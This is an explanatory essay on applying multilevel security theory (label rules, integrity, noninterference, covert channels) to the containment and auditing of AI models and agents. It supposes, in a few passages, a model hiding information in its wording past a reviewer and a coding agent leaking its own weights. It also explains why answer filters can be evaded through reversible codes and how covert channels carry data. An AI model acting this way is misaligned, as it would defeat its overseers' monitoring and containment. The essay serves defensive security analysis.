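# Multilevel security and the containment and auditing of highly capable AI models

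## What multilevel security is, and what it would have to protect in an AI system

Multilevel security (MLS) means running a computer that holds information at several classification levels without letting any of it reach users who lack permission to see it. The US military and its contractors began working out the rules in the early 1970s, when one expensive machine had to serve many users. They wanted rules that would hold even if some of the software on the machine was hostile. Developers of AI models now face a related problem, because the models are worth stealing and act for their users through software that can read files and send messages.

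### Levels, clearances and compartments

Governments classify a document by the damage its disclosure could do. The American levels, from lowest to highest, are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Governments give people clearances on the same scale after investigating their trustworthiness. A clearance alone does not give someone access to every document at its level, because they must also need the information for their work. Cryptosmith's tutorial *MLS Introduction* (2005) gives the example of an employee with a Secret clearance who works on a cryptographic device. She may read the Secret papers about that device but not those about spy satellites.

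Compartments turn some of these restrictions by topic into formal markings. A file marked Secret with the compartment Ace is open only to people with at least a Secret clearance and access to Ace. The level and the compartments together make up the file's label. The US Defense Department defined how to compare two labels in its 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book and reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Rainbow Books*. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. Top Secret Ace dominates Secret Ace. Neither Secret Ace nor Secret Bar dominates the other, so information may not pass between them. The number of possible labels grows quickly with the number of compartments. Three levels and ten compartments allow 3 × 2¹⁰, or 3,072, labels.

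### Several levels on one machine

A locked cabinet for each level protects paper documents fairly well. The equivalent for computers was a separate machine for each level, which few organisations could afford. Some sites used one machine for different levels at different times, such as Secret work in the morning and Top Secret work later, but this risked leaving data from one session in memory or on the disk for the next. Others ran in "system high" mode, where every user had to be cleared for the most secret data on the machine, even if their work didn't require it.

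By 1972 the US Air Force wanted an alternative to single-level operation. The consultant James Anderson (1972) reported to it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that single-level operation was neither operationally nor economically feasible for many of its systems. By the informal accounts of security staff, computers disclosed secrets by accident less often than people handling paper did. The Air Force kept different levels off the same machine because of the "malicious user", someone with a low clearance and the ability to write programs who set out to break the controls from inside. Operating systems of the day had more than 100,000 instructions, and most of that code ran with full privileges, so a flaw almost anywhere in it could give such a user control of the whole machine. The Air Force also did not write these systems itself, so a programmer at the manufacturer could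 have left a trap door, a hidden way past the controls, for an accomplice to use years later.

A Trojan horse is a program that does something useful and also something hidden. A program normally inherits the permissions of whoever runs it, so an attacker can get a cleared user's access without breaking in. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, looked back at a security assessment of Multics, a time-sharing system that was safer than its contemporaries. They judged the assessment's demonstration that malicious software could subvert the protection considerably more important than any of the individual flaws it found. Individual flaws can be repaired one by one, but defending against malicious software requires a rule that holds whatever the software does.

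### The two Bell-LaPadula rules

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research contractor MITRE, supplied the rules that most later systems adopted. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, described a computer as a set of subjects, which are running programs, and objects, such as files. A subject is a surrogate for a user, and both subjects and objects carry labels. In the usual statement the rules are these:

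- **No read up** (the simple security property). A program may read an object only if the program's label dominates the object's.
- **No write down** (the \*-property, pronounced "star property"). A program may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the program's.

The first rule copies office practice, but the second has no real counterpart on paper, where an organisation trusts its cleared staff not to copy secrets into open files. The second rule was added in the second volume of the MITRE work. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) gives the reasoning. A program that can read a more secret object while writing to a less secret one might move information from the first to the second. The label on the second object would then be wrong, and a system with wrong labels can't control who sees what, so it must refuse that combination of accesses. The argument covers accidental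 leaks as well as deliberate ones, since a faulty program can also make labels wrong.

Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance wants a tool for tidying up reports. Someone with no clearance has written one with a hidden copying function and left it where anyone can run it. The same person has created an Unclassified file and set its permissions so that anyone can write to it.

The analyst runs the tool in a Secret session, so the tool runs with a Secret label. It opens a Secret report. The first rule correctly allows this, because the analyst wanted the tool to tidy up Secret reports. The hidden function then tries to open the Unclassified file and write the report into it. On an ordinary system the attempt succeeds, because the analyst may read the report and the owner of the other file has let everybody write to it. Under the second rule the system refuses, because the file's Unclassified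 label does not dominate the program's Secret label. If the analyst had run the tool in an Unclassified session, it could have written to the attacker's file, but the first rule would have kept it from reading the report.

No session level allows the copy. If *L*(x) is the label of x and ≥ means "dominates", then reading the report requires *L*(program) ≥ *L*(report), and writing the copy requires *L*(copy) ≥ *L*(program). Together they give *L*(copy) ≥ *L*(report), so the copy must be at least as secret as the original. Passing the report through a chain of programs doesn't avoid this, because each step obeys the same inequality. The system enforces the rule by comparing labels, without using any information about the program's code or its author's intentions.

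The rules have two limits. They protect only secrecy, so a hostile program may still be able to damage the analyst's Secret files. They also block programs that have to move information to a lower level, for instance to release a declassified report. Bell allowed for "trusted" subjects, exempt from the second rule, provided someone first shows that they will not mix levels in the way the rule is meant to prevent. Much of the later argument over the model concerns such exceptions and what the model's proofs establish.

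### What has to surround the rules

Ordinary file permissions are discretionary, which means that the owner of a file decides who may use it. A Trojan horse running as the owner can therefore also grant access. Under *mandatory access control*, the system enforces the label rules on everyone, and neither users nor their programs can switch them off.

Anderson proposed enforcing the policy with a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, other programs or devices. It must be resistant to tampering, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to show that it is correct. The *trusted computing base* is the wider set of hardware and software whose failure could break the policy. The Orange Book calls for keeping it as simple as its job permits, since confidence in it falls as the code grows. A large AI model contains billions of learned numbers,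 far too many for people to show that it is correct. By the field's reasoning, it therefore belongs outside the trusted computing base, among the programs that might be hostile.

A *covert channel* is a path not built for communication that can still carry information from the more secret side of a boundary (High) to the less secret side (Low). For example, programs at different levels may share a disk or a processor, and one program can detect the other's use of it. The two rules do not cover such signals, and *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu's tutorial on rules of this family, puts covert channels outside their scope. An *air gap*, the absence of any network connection to the outside, is a cruder measure that removes network paths, but people and portable storage can still carry information across it.

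*Accreditation* is an official's decision to accept the risk of running a particular system with secret data in a particular place. A system needs this approval before it may hold secrets, whatever security mechanisms it has. Under the Orange Book's definitions, the decision rests on an evaluation of the hardware and software and also of the staff, the building and the procedures. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), which includes the Orange Book, as withdrawn in 2000. NIST's Risk Management Framework has since replaced the older accreditation process, according to Cryptosmith, but someone must still accept the risk.

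### Weights, answers and agents

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is stored as files of numbers called *model weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and they hold nearly everything training achieved. Anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission and train it further, including to remove its safeguards.

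Most users have no direct access to the weights. They send text to a server, where a program splits it into small units and uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next unit is. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete, then sends only the answer back to the user.

An *agent* is a model with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a list of tools, such as a file reader, an email account and a way to run code. When the model outputs a request to use one, the program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model continue. The owner's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email therefore reach the model in one stream of text. This makes *prompt injection* possible, where text planted in the data an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions.

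### Three places for a model in the scheme

A developer might label a model's weights High because of what the model can do, or because it trained on secret documents and may have retained some of their contents. The first rule is then easy to apply: no program without the right label may read the files. The second is harder, because the program that answers queries has to read the weights, so it runs at High, and every answer to an uncleared customer is a write to Low. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid the model to answer anyone not cleared to read the weights. A public service therefore needs an exception of the kind Bell described, and the demonstration he asked for would have to show, partly by measurement, that answers do not give the weights away.

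An agent is also a subject, a program that acts for a user, and the old analysis of Trojan horses applies closely to it. In Cryptosmith's example, a macro, a small program hidden in a word-processing document, starts running when a user with a Top Secret clearance opens the file. A prompt injection reaches an agent in much the same way, through a document that somebody asked it to read. The label rules would not need to recognise the planted text, because an agent that had read a Secret file could write nothing below Secret, whoever's instructions it was following. The drawback is that an assistant that had read its owner's confidential mail could no longer post to a public website or answer an outside correspondent, which are tasks people want assistants to do.

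A model could also send hidden signals. Suppose a model works at High and a reviewer passes its reports to Low. The same approved facts can be worded in many ways, and the choice of wording could carry information that the reviewer does not notice. Researchers disagree about how likely a model is to do this, whether because someone tampered with its training or because it acquired aims of its own. The MLS tradition does not depend on settling that dispute, since it treats any program outside the trusted computing base as possibly hostile. The label rules work well against the analyst's tool, but they do not help once a report has permission to leave High.

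One deployment can combine all of these. A coding agent at an AI company may run on the company's own servers, for an employee who can access the storage that holds the agent's weights. The model might then leak its own weights, which are the secret to be protected.

### Two meanings of audit

The 1985 Orange Book describes a computer security audit trail as a set of records that lets an investigator trace a transaction forwards to its results or backwards to its source. It requires enough detail to connect each action to the person who took it or the person on whose behalf the system took it. The second case fits an AI agent acting for a user fairly well.

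In AI governance, an "audit" usually means an examination of a model, or of the company that made it, by outsiders, rather than a record. The closest equivalent in the older scheme is evaluation, for which developers had to give evaluators their test plans and results and, for the highest class, formal arguments about the design. "Log" is the safer word for the record and "outside examination" for the visit. The two serve different purposes. A complete log may go unread, and even a thorough examiner may depend on logs that the company chose to keep. Outside examination also conflicts with containment, because an outsider must see some of what is in a High system to check it properly.

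### The question and the evidence

How far do rules made for files and conventional programs apply to model weights, agents and hidden signals in a model's output, and where would their known failures recur? Mathematical proofs can establish what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether a trained model meets them. Experiments on agents and measurements of leakage quantify how particular systems perform under particular attacks, but a new attack can overturn the results. The record of systems that governments built and accredited is the best guide to cost and to what users will tolerate, but those systems did not contain anything like a modern AI model. Expert standards for protecting weights rest largely on judgement. Case reports prove that a failure can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does, because they omit failures that nobody noticed. Audit practice shows what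 outsiders have managed to check.

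## Theory: what the information-flow models prove, and whether a trained model fits them

### The security theorem

The two Bell-LaPadula rules govern single accesses, but a designer also wants to know that no sequence of permitted steps ends with a program reading something above its label. Bell and LaPadula proved this in 1973 and named the result the Basic Security Theorem. They described the computer at any moment by a state (*b*, *M*, *f*), where *b* is the set of accesses in progress, each a pair of a program and a file, *M* is the table of ordinary file permissions, and *f* assigns the labels. A state is secure if, for every pair in *b*, the program's label dominates the file's.

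Suppose that each step from one state to the next state (*b*\*, *M*\*, *f*\*) meets two conditions:

- *f*\* = *f*, so no label changes.
- Every access in *b*\* that was not already in *b* obeys the read rule.

If labels stay the same and every new access obeys the rule, a computer that starts in a secure state stays secure. The proof is by induction. Accesses carried over from a secure state already obeyed the rule, and they still do because the labels are the same. New accesses obey it by assumption. The next state is therefore secure, and the same argument applies to each later step.

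The proof doesn't use *M*, so, as Bell and LaPadula pointed out, a computer that never lets anyone read anything also satisfies the theorem. They proved a second version in which labels may change, provided that clearances only rise and file labels only fall. Both changes keep the program's label above the file's, so the induction still works. It works regardless of who lowered a file's label or whether they had a good reason.

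A 1976 version of the model included the rule against writing down, and its theorem covered it. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), McLean replaced the rule with its opposite, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the result. The proof by induction works for almost any definition of a secure state, so it is no evidence that a particular definition is good. McLean acknowledged that Bell and LaPadula had only wanted to show that security can be proved by induction, and that other people had read more into the theorem.

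### System Z and tranquility

McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, sharpened the objection with an imaginary computer called System Z. It has one type of step. Whenever a program asks for access to anything, the system lowers every label on the machine to the bottom level and grants the request. All labels are then equal, so every state is secure by the model's definition, and yet everyone can read everything. (A milder version appears in a survey by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, in *Security Policies*, where a user asks the administrator to declassify a file for a while. This is Ross Anderson, not the James Anderson of the 1972 report.)

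The missing condition is *tranquility*, a limit on label changes. *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (Bell, 1988) distinguished two forms. Under strong tranquility, which the 1973 theorem assumed, file labels never change once the system is running. Under weak tranquility, they change only when a subject with the authority to change them explicitly asks. McLean had already considered and rejected this answer because the 1976 model did not include tranquility and one of the model's rules violated it. He added that a model with no exceptions to tranquility would be too restrictive to be practical.

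Bell agreed that System Z meets the model's definition but denied that this was a flaw, because the definition covered a few chosen properties and designers who did not want mass downgrading could forbid it. He also described a case where they would want it, in which soldiers acting as forward observers carry a computer that must destroy its secrets if the soldiers are about to be captured. The computer overwrites every file and then marks them all Unclassified. This is the same relabelling as in System Z, and it is safe only because the files have been overwritten, which the model does not represent.

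The dispute matters for AI because releasing a model also changes its label. If a laboratory trained a model on secret files and then marked the weights Unclassified, every later state would be secure under the second 1973 theorem. The safety of the release would depend on what information the weights still held, which the theorem does not address.

### Labels for combined data

Training mixes data from many sources, so the next thing a designer needs is a rule for labelling mixtures. Denning (1976) supplied one by adding to the set of labels an operator that takes the labels of two pieces of data and gives the label of anything computed from both. For military labels the operator takes the higher of the two levels and all the compartments of both, as *Examples of Lattices*, an article in the US National Security Agency's *Cryptologic Quarterly*, sets out. Writing the operator as ⊔:

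(level₁, compartments₁) ⊔ (level₂, compartments₂) = (max(level₁, level₂), compartments₁ ∪ compartments₂)

Combining Secret Crypto data with Top Secret Nuclear data gives Top Secret Crypto Nuclear data. This is the least label that dominates both sources, because any other label that dominates both also dominates this one. A set of labels in which every pair has such a least upper bound, and a matching greatest lower bound, is a *lattice*. If an agency has never created a label that includes both Crypto and Nuclear, its labels do not form a lattice, and data that combines the two has no valid label.

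Denning also distinguished static labels, which stay fixed, from dynamic ones, which vary with an object's contents. The common dynamic scheme is the *high-water mark*. A program starts with a low label, takes on the label of everything it reads, and passes the accumulated label to everything it writes afterwards. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a program that reads Secret Crypto files and then opens one marked Top Secret Daffodil. From then on, all its output is labelled Top Secret Crypto Daffodil, and it can no longer write to its own temporary files at Secret Crypto. Most ordinary software has to be rewritten to cope with losing access to its files halfway through a job.

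Labels under this scheme can only rise. A component that serves many users accumulates compartments until no single person may read its output, a failure known as *label explosion*. Administrators then tend to exempt the component from the rules, which adds it to the trusted computing base. A 1980s project to build workstations with floating labels had the same problem. According to Anderson and colleagues, the labels rose too far and too fast when implemented correctly, and when they rose more slowly they failed to block some of the flows they were supposed to stop.

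### Integrity, the rules in reverse

Secrecy concerns who may learn something, and *integrity* concerns who may alter it. Ken Biba noticed in 1975 that reversing the Bell-LaPadula rules gives a policy for integrity. A higher level now means more trustworthy. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. In a heart monitor, for example, ordinary users can read the calibration data but only a technician can change it. The high-water mark becomes a *low-water mark*, under which a result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy source.

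Biba's rules describe prompt injection better than the secrecy rules do. An agent that reads a stranger's email is reading down, and if it then acts on its owner's calendar it is writing up. Training raises a model's secrecy label to that of its most sensitive training file, and under the low-water mark rule it also lowers the model's integrity label to that of its least trustworthy file. Developers train most large models on text from the open web, which anyone can write, so the rule, applied strictly, rates these models as no more trustworthy than an anonymous web page.

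Biba's policy needs as many exceptions in practice as Bell-LaPadula. Since Vista, Windows has attached integrity levels to files and programs, and it runs downloaded material at a low level. Microsoft kept Biba's rule against writing up but dropped the rule against reading down.

### Noninterference

The Bell-LaPadula rules apply only to what a designer has listed as a read or a write. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a condition on what Low can observe instead, which they called *noninterference*. Let *w* be a sequence of inputs to a system, some from High users and some from Low, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with High's inputs removed. Let view_L(*w*) be everything that Low sees when the system runs on *w*. Noninterference requires, for every *w*:

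view_L(*w*) = view_L(purge(*w*))

Under noninterference, Low sees exactly what it would have seen if High had done nothing. Anderson and colleagues compare this with telephone tapping. Modern exchanges implement a tap as a conference call with a silent third party, and the charge for the conference must not appear on the suspect's bill. A designer who thought only about reads and writes could easily overlook the bill. Noninterference covers the bill if the designer counts it as part of what the suspect sees. Similarly, if view_L leaves out response times, a proof of noninterference gives no assurance about timing.

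In this form the condition assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. David Sutherland's *nondeducibility* (1986) drops that assumption and requires only that Low can never rule out any High input with certainty. Anderson and colleagues call it "hopelessly weak", since Low may still be 99% sure what High's input was. A language model gives every possible next unit of text some probability, often a tiny one, so unless the operator cuts off the unlikely units, any answer could in principle have come from any set of weights. A model that recited a secret file word for word would therefore still satisfy nondeducibility. A useful condition for such a system has to require that Low's probability of seeing each output stays the same whatever High does.

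### Secure parts, insecure whole

Proofs about components do not automatically add up to a proof about the system. Anderson and colleagues show this with a small encryption device. It has two High inputs, H1 and H2, a High output, H3, and a Low output, L. Inside, a generator produces a random bit R for each bit of input. The device sends R out at H3 and sends this out at L:

L = H1 xor H2 xor R

The xor of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Since R is random, L is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever H1 and H2 are. Someone who sees only L therefore learns nothing about H1 or H2, so the device on its own is provably secure.

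Now connect H3 to H2 with a wire. The wire carries High data from one High socket to another, so it is harmless too. But H2 now equals R, and:

L = H1 xor R xor R = H1

because any bit xor itself is 0. The secret input comes out at Low unencrypted.

Nondeducibility and noninterference can both fail when designers connect systems that satisfy them, although theorists have found stricter properties that still hold. The failures come from feedback between the systems, and several of the formal models do compose without it. An AI agent depends on feedback, because the result of each tool call goes back to the model. A developer could therefore prove security properties of the model and of each tool and still know little about the security of the agent.

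### How well a trained model meets the assumptions

The read rule is easy to apply to a stored file of weights. The difficulties start with how the file came about.

The information-flow models assume that information sits in separate objects, each with its own label. Training adjusts the same weights in response to all the documents, and no known method can afterwards divide them into a part that came from the Secret files and a part that did not. Denning's operator therefore has to apply to the weights as a whole.

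The information-flow models also assume that subjects, which act, are clearly separate from objects, which hold data. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that a language model acts both as a subject that gives instructions and as a tool that carries them out. Because of prompt injection, a file the language model opens may also work as a command, which an object in the Bell-LaPadula model never does.

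Tranquility is easier to satisfy. The weights usually do not change while the model answers questions, and further training produces a new file, which can have a new label. Only a conversation's label needs to float upwards, as users and tools add text to the conversation. When the operator starts a new conversation with nothing carried over, the label drops back to that of the weights, whereas long-running conventional programs can rarely clear earlier data so cleanly.

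### A model trained on two compartments

Suppose an agency trains one model on files marked Secret Crypto and files marked Secret Nuclear. The weights take the label

(Secret, {Crypto}) ⊔ (Secret, {Nuclear}) = (Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear})

and by the two Bell-LaPadula rules every answer must carry at least that label too.

An officer with a Secret clearance and access to Crypto asks the model a question about a cipher machine. She may send the question, since that is writing up, but she may not read the reply, because its label includes Nuclear and her access does not. This holds even if the reply draws only on Crypto files that she wrote herself, or if she only asked how to spell a word. A colleague with access to Nuclear alone may not read the model's replies either, even though the two of them between them have access to every file in the training set.

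The rule is cautious but defensible, because the label marks what an answer might contain. Nobody can trace an answer back to particular training files, so nobody can show that a given answer is free of Nuclear material. The rule restricts access more as the training data covers more compartments. A model trained on ten compartments could answer only people who have access to all ten, and there may be very few such people, or none. Training therefore causes label explosion in a single step, which is the obvious obstacle to any plan to train one model on an agency's classified archive.

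### Ways round the combined label

The agency could train a separate model for each compartment. Tiwari and colleagues proposed this in 2023, along with a way to combine the models for users with several permissions. This approach satisfies the label rules without exception, but each model is trained on only a fraction of the data.

*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) measured that drawback. No access-controlled collections are public, so the researchers used 22,742 reviews of 50 films and 10,829 recipes for ten kinds of dish, and treated each film or dish as an access level. They further trained a public model on these texts in different ways. Their method, also called DOMBA, trains two models, each on about half of the access levels, and then adjusts the pair for each level so that both have been trained on the texts that level's users may read. For each possible next unit of text,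 the system scores how strongly each model favours it and uses the lower score. A detail that only one model has learned gets a low score from the other, so it rarely appears in the output.

The table gives perplexity on new text from each access level. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next unit of text, so lower is better. The table also gives the success of an attack that tries to tell real secrets, such as the names of a film's cast, from decoys. An attack score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

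| Method | Perplexity: recipes | Perplexity: films | Attack: recipes | Attack: films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all levels, no protection | 15.61 | 41.55 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A separate model for each level | 27.87 | 54.18 | not tested, secure by design | not tested, secure by design |
| DOMBA | 16.85 | 42.48 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA recovers nearly all the quality that separate models lose. Segal and colleagues also proved a limit on how much more the combined model can favour any unit of text than either of its two models does, and that no other way of combining them guarantees a lower limit. The protection depends on levels that share secrets being in the same half, which they expect to hold in most organisations but did not test. Running two models also takes more computing than running one. The attack still did somewhat better than chance, so by Denning's rule the answers keep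 the full combined label, and an official would have to accept the remaining leak.

The experiment used a 2018 model with 117 million weights because the training data of newer models might already cover the films. A large modern model starts with much more general knowledge, so training it separately for each compartment may reduce its performance less than it did in this experiment.

**Retrieval filtered by clearance.** Wutschitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 to keep restricted files out of training altogether. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant documents that the user may read and adds them to the model's input. The label of the answer is then

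*L*(answer) = *L*(weights) ⊔ *L*(question) ⊔ *L*(documents)

If the weights are Unclassified and the user's label dominates those of the question and the documents, it also dominates the answer's label, because ⊔ gives the least label that covers the weights, the question and the documents. This proof assumes nothing about what the model does with its input, so it holds even if the model is hostile. It does assume that the search program filters correctly and that conversations stay separate. Both are jobs for conventional software, which people can inspect, but an index of all the files carries their combined label, and the program that searches it has to be trusted.

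Relying on retrieval instead of training limits what the model can learn. Segal and colleagues, citing Tiwari, note that retrieval alone may not be enough to teach a model an organisation's writing style or specialised vocabulary. A handful of retrieved documents would also be less useful to an analyst who wants answers based on patterns across thousands of files.

**A trusted declassifier.** The agency could keep the single model and let a trusted subject, a person or a program, release answers to people who lack access to one of the compartments. The standard example is an editing program that helps an analyst cut a Top Secret report down to a Secret one. The Bell-LaPadula rules do not help check such a program, so all the assurance must come from elsewhere.

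A human reviewer needs access to both compartments and has to read every answer, which removes most of the benefit of an automatic assistant. The reviewer can also miss things. Anderson and colleagues describe a British system that let users lower the label on their own work after confirming the release, and warn that a malicious program could attach secret material to something the user meant to send. An automatic reviewer is faster, but it must recognise Nuclear information in any wording.

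### A public chatbot with secret weights

A commercial chatbot reverses the arrangement. Here the training data may be largely public while the weights are the secret, and anyone may ask questions. Treat the weights *W* as High's input and the customer's questions *q* as Low's. Noninterference would require

view_L(*W*, *q*) = view_L(no weights, *q*)

so customers would have to get the same answers with the weights removed. Put another way, trained weights and random ones would have to give identical answers. No useful chatbot can meet that condition. The dependence is the product, and better engineering will not remove it.

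The amount of information that gets out can still be limited. If a model chooses each unit of text from a vocabulary of *V*, an answer of *n* units carries at most *n* × log₂*V* bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000, an answer of 500 units carries at most about 8,300 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. A model with 500 billion weights of two bytes each takes up a terabyte, so sending a complete copy would take about a billion answers, even if the model used its answers to transmit its weights as efficiently as possible. This bound holds for any model, and limiting the length and number of answers directly lowers the total that can get out.

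The limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. A 256-bit encryption key that a model had memorised would fit into a single answer many times over. Someone who wants a model with similar abilities also doesn't need an exact copy. How much ordinary answers give away has to be measured.

### The limits of filtering answers

A filter that reads each answer and blocks the forbidden ones can supplement a limit on quantity. Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter that judges answers by their meaning can be fully reliable. Their theorem assumes that a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code a user specifies, and that the filter has no access to the code. A forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the reader can decode it. For any harmless-looking answer, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer. The filter cannot rule this out, so it has to block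 the answer. The same reasoning applies to every other answer, so a fully reliable filter must either pass everything or block everything.

They add that several permitted answers may together amount to a forbidden one, which a filter that checks one answer at a time cannot detect. Even a filter that allows only two different answers lets one bit through each time. For filters that judge program code, they cite Rice's theorem that no general procedure can decide from a program's text how it will behave.

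Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. They assume a model that can reliably follow complicated instructions. The models of 2023 often made mistakes doing this, although the researchers expected better models with access to code tools to manage it. Rice's theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A user can assemble a forbidden answer from pieces only if they already know which pieces to ask for. The strict impossibility result does not cover filters that see the question together with the answer, and the analysis leaves out methods that examine the model's internal workings.

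Another reason for caution about the theorem is that its standard is certainty. A filter that stops 99% of leaks fails that standard, just as a Low observer who is 99% sure of a secret has learned nothing under nondeducibility. An operator whose users are mostly honest may find the 99% filter well worth having. The filter is much harder to justify as a trusted declassifier between Secret compartments, where the model itself counts as possibly hostile.

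Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, and they propose levels for systems built from language models. They put integrity first because prompt injection was their main practical concern. A tool may carry out instructions only from a subject at its own level or above. Subjects may read only from their own level or above and may change only objects at their own level or below. They show that these rules reduce to Biba's under suitable simplifications, so Biba's guarantees carry over, and they note that designers could adapt the scheme to confidentiality.

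Many of the models in the scheme start at the lowest level and take on the level of the first subject to give them instructions. This fits the theory badly, because levels do not rise in this way under a low-water mark, and a model trained on untrustworthy text does not become trustworthy just because a trusted employee is using it. The guarantees therefore depend on the weights being sound to begin with, and the rules include no check for that.

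The scheme's designers acknowledge that it is also too restrictive to use alone, so it needs filters that can safely pass information between levels. The filter they consider verifiable is a fixed list of approved sentence templates. The system picks the best match and stores the variable details separately. An operator could check every template in advance. If the inputs also had to follow templates and the model always gave the same output for the same input, a lookup table could replace the model.

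## Theory: hidden channels and what a log can prove

Even if a model can answer only with sentences from a fixed, approved list, someone can still learn information from how long an answer takes, or from how much the model slows other programs on the same machine. Research on such leaks began with a three-page note by Butler Lampson, then at Xerox.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The operating system can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but the program needs some of the data to do its work. Lampson asked how to keep it from passing that data to the program's owner, and called this the confinement problem. The customer can complain about wrong results if the program works badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

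Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can read. A less obvious one is the bill that the owner has to receive, because the amount could encode part of the data. The program could also vary its load on the machine, and another program could notice the difference in speed. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would get the data through as long as the effect was not zero.

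Total isolation would solve the problem, but a program that can't call any other program, including the operating system, is of little use. Lampson proposed instead that the customer should determine everything that goes into the bill and the load on the machine. The operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. He expected this to take a lot of resources. A customer who could accept some leakage could use fewer by only limiting its rate, and the US government later adopted that approach.

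Anyone who sends confidential papers to a hosted AI model is in the same position as Lampson's customer. Lampson also required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. An agent that keeps notes for later use violates that condition, unlike a model that starts each conversation afresh.

### Storage channels, timing channels and capacity

Lampson used "covert" only for effects such as the load on the machine. Later writers also applied it to leaks through stored data. In a *storage channel*, one program changes something in storage and another detects the change, directly or indirectly. In a *timing channel*, one program varies its use of a shared resource, such as the processor, and another observes the effect on its own response times. The US government's handbook, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), kept the distinction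 because the Orange Book used it, but noted that it has no fundamental basis in theory.

One of Gligor's storage channels arises because Unix refuses to delete a directory that still has files in it. Suppose a Low user tries to delete a directory whose contents are High. If Unix refuses, the user learns that the directory is not empty, so a High program can signal one bit by putting a file there or leaving the directory empty. No program has read above its level or written below it. Unix could drop the refusal, as Multics did, but existing programs depend on it. Timing channels are harder to eliminate by design, because they appear wherever programs at different levels share a processor or a memory connection.

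The *capacity* of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information without errors. If N(*t*) is the number of different messages that a sender could complete in time *t*, then

C = lim (log₂ N(*t*)) / *t*, as *t* → ∞

If every bit takes *T* seconds, there are 2^(*t*/*T*) possible messages in *t* seconds, and the capacity is 1/*T* bits per second. Gligor calculated this capacity for channels in Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix, running on a desktop computer of the time. A channel through one of the system's internal tables took about 21 milliseconds per bit, or about 47 bits per second. The directory channel took about 1.75 seconds per bit, or 0.57 bits per second.

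### The rates that evaluators accepted

The official rates come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the Orange Book. It classes any channel faster than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed and it seems wrong to call a system secure if it leaks data as fast as a terminal prints. It treats channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, given the cost of slowing them further. It also recommends that systems be able to audit, where possible, the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

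Gligor turned this into a procedure. Developers first look for every variable inside the trusted computing base that a High program can alter and a Low program can detect. They then measure or estimate each channel's maximum rate, assuming that no other programs are running to add noise. They may ignore channels slower than 0.1 bits per second. Where possible, they eliminate the faster ones, often by giving each level its own share of the resource. They use delays or random noise to slow the rest to 1 bit per second or less, and make sure the system can record the use of any that still exceed 0.1 bits per second.

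Some ways of slowing a channel reduce performance much more than others. Many systems number new processes in sequence, which creates a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random reduces that rate to almost nothing, with a negligible effect on performance. Randomising the clocks that programs can see, a technique its designers called "fuzzy time", reduced performance by 5 to 6% on one machine. Adding decoy programs can remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity, but the decoys slow everyone's work.

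These rates were guidance, and a system with a channel faster than 1 bit per second could still pass evaluation. The Orange Book required developers of class B2 systems to search for storage channels, estimate their rates and provide a means of auditing them. Class B3 added timing channels, and the highest class, A1, required formal methods. Gligor conceded that no specific policy justified the figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and wanted accreditors to set limits for each installation. The current NIST rule, reproduced in csf.tools' *SC-31*, leaves the maximum rate to each organisation.

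Gligor also acknowledged that an audit of covert channels could establish little. Investigators generally cannot recover what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first, and they cannot distinguish encrypted data from noise. Many operations that carry a signal are also part of normal work, so adjusting a detector to raise fewer false alarms makes it miss more leaks. Auditing is impractical for some timing channels, such as those through shared memory hardware.

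### The case for no leak at all

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, objected to the idea of an acceptable rate for covert channels. They argued that a slow channel only delays a spy. In their example, a channel delivers one bit every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of its bits wrong. A hostile program could still convey the answer to a yes-or-no question with 99% confidence in about five hours by repeating it. They accepted covert channels where every user has clearance for everything on the machine, where nobody could have installed hostile software, or where the secrets expire before they can leak. They thought most installations met none of these conditions.

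They traced many of the channels to the way computers share resources. An efficient system gives processor time to whichever level needs it at the moment, so Low can tell when High is busy. Proctor and Neumann described three alternatives:

- Static allocation gives each level a fixed share, even if the share sits idle.
- Delayed allocation lets High borrow what Low isn't using, but makes Low wait equally long for a resource whether or not High has borrowed it.
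- Manual allocation changes the shares only in response to actions that no program can fake, such as a person logging in.

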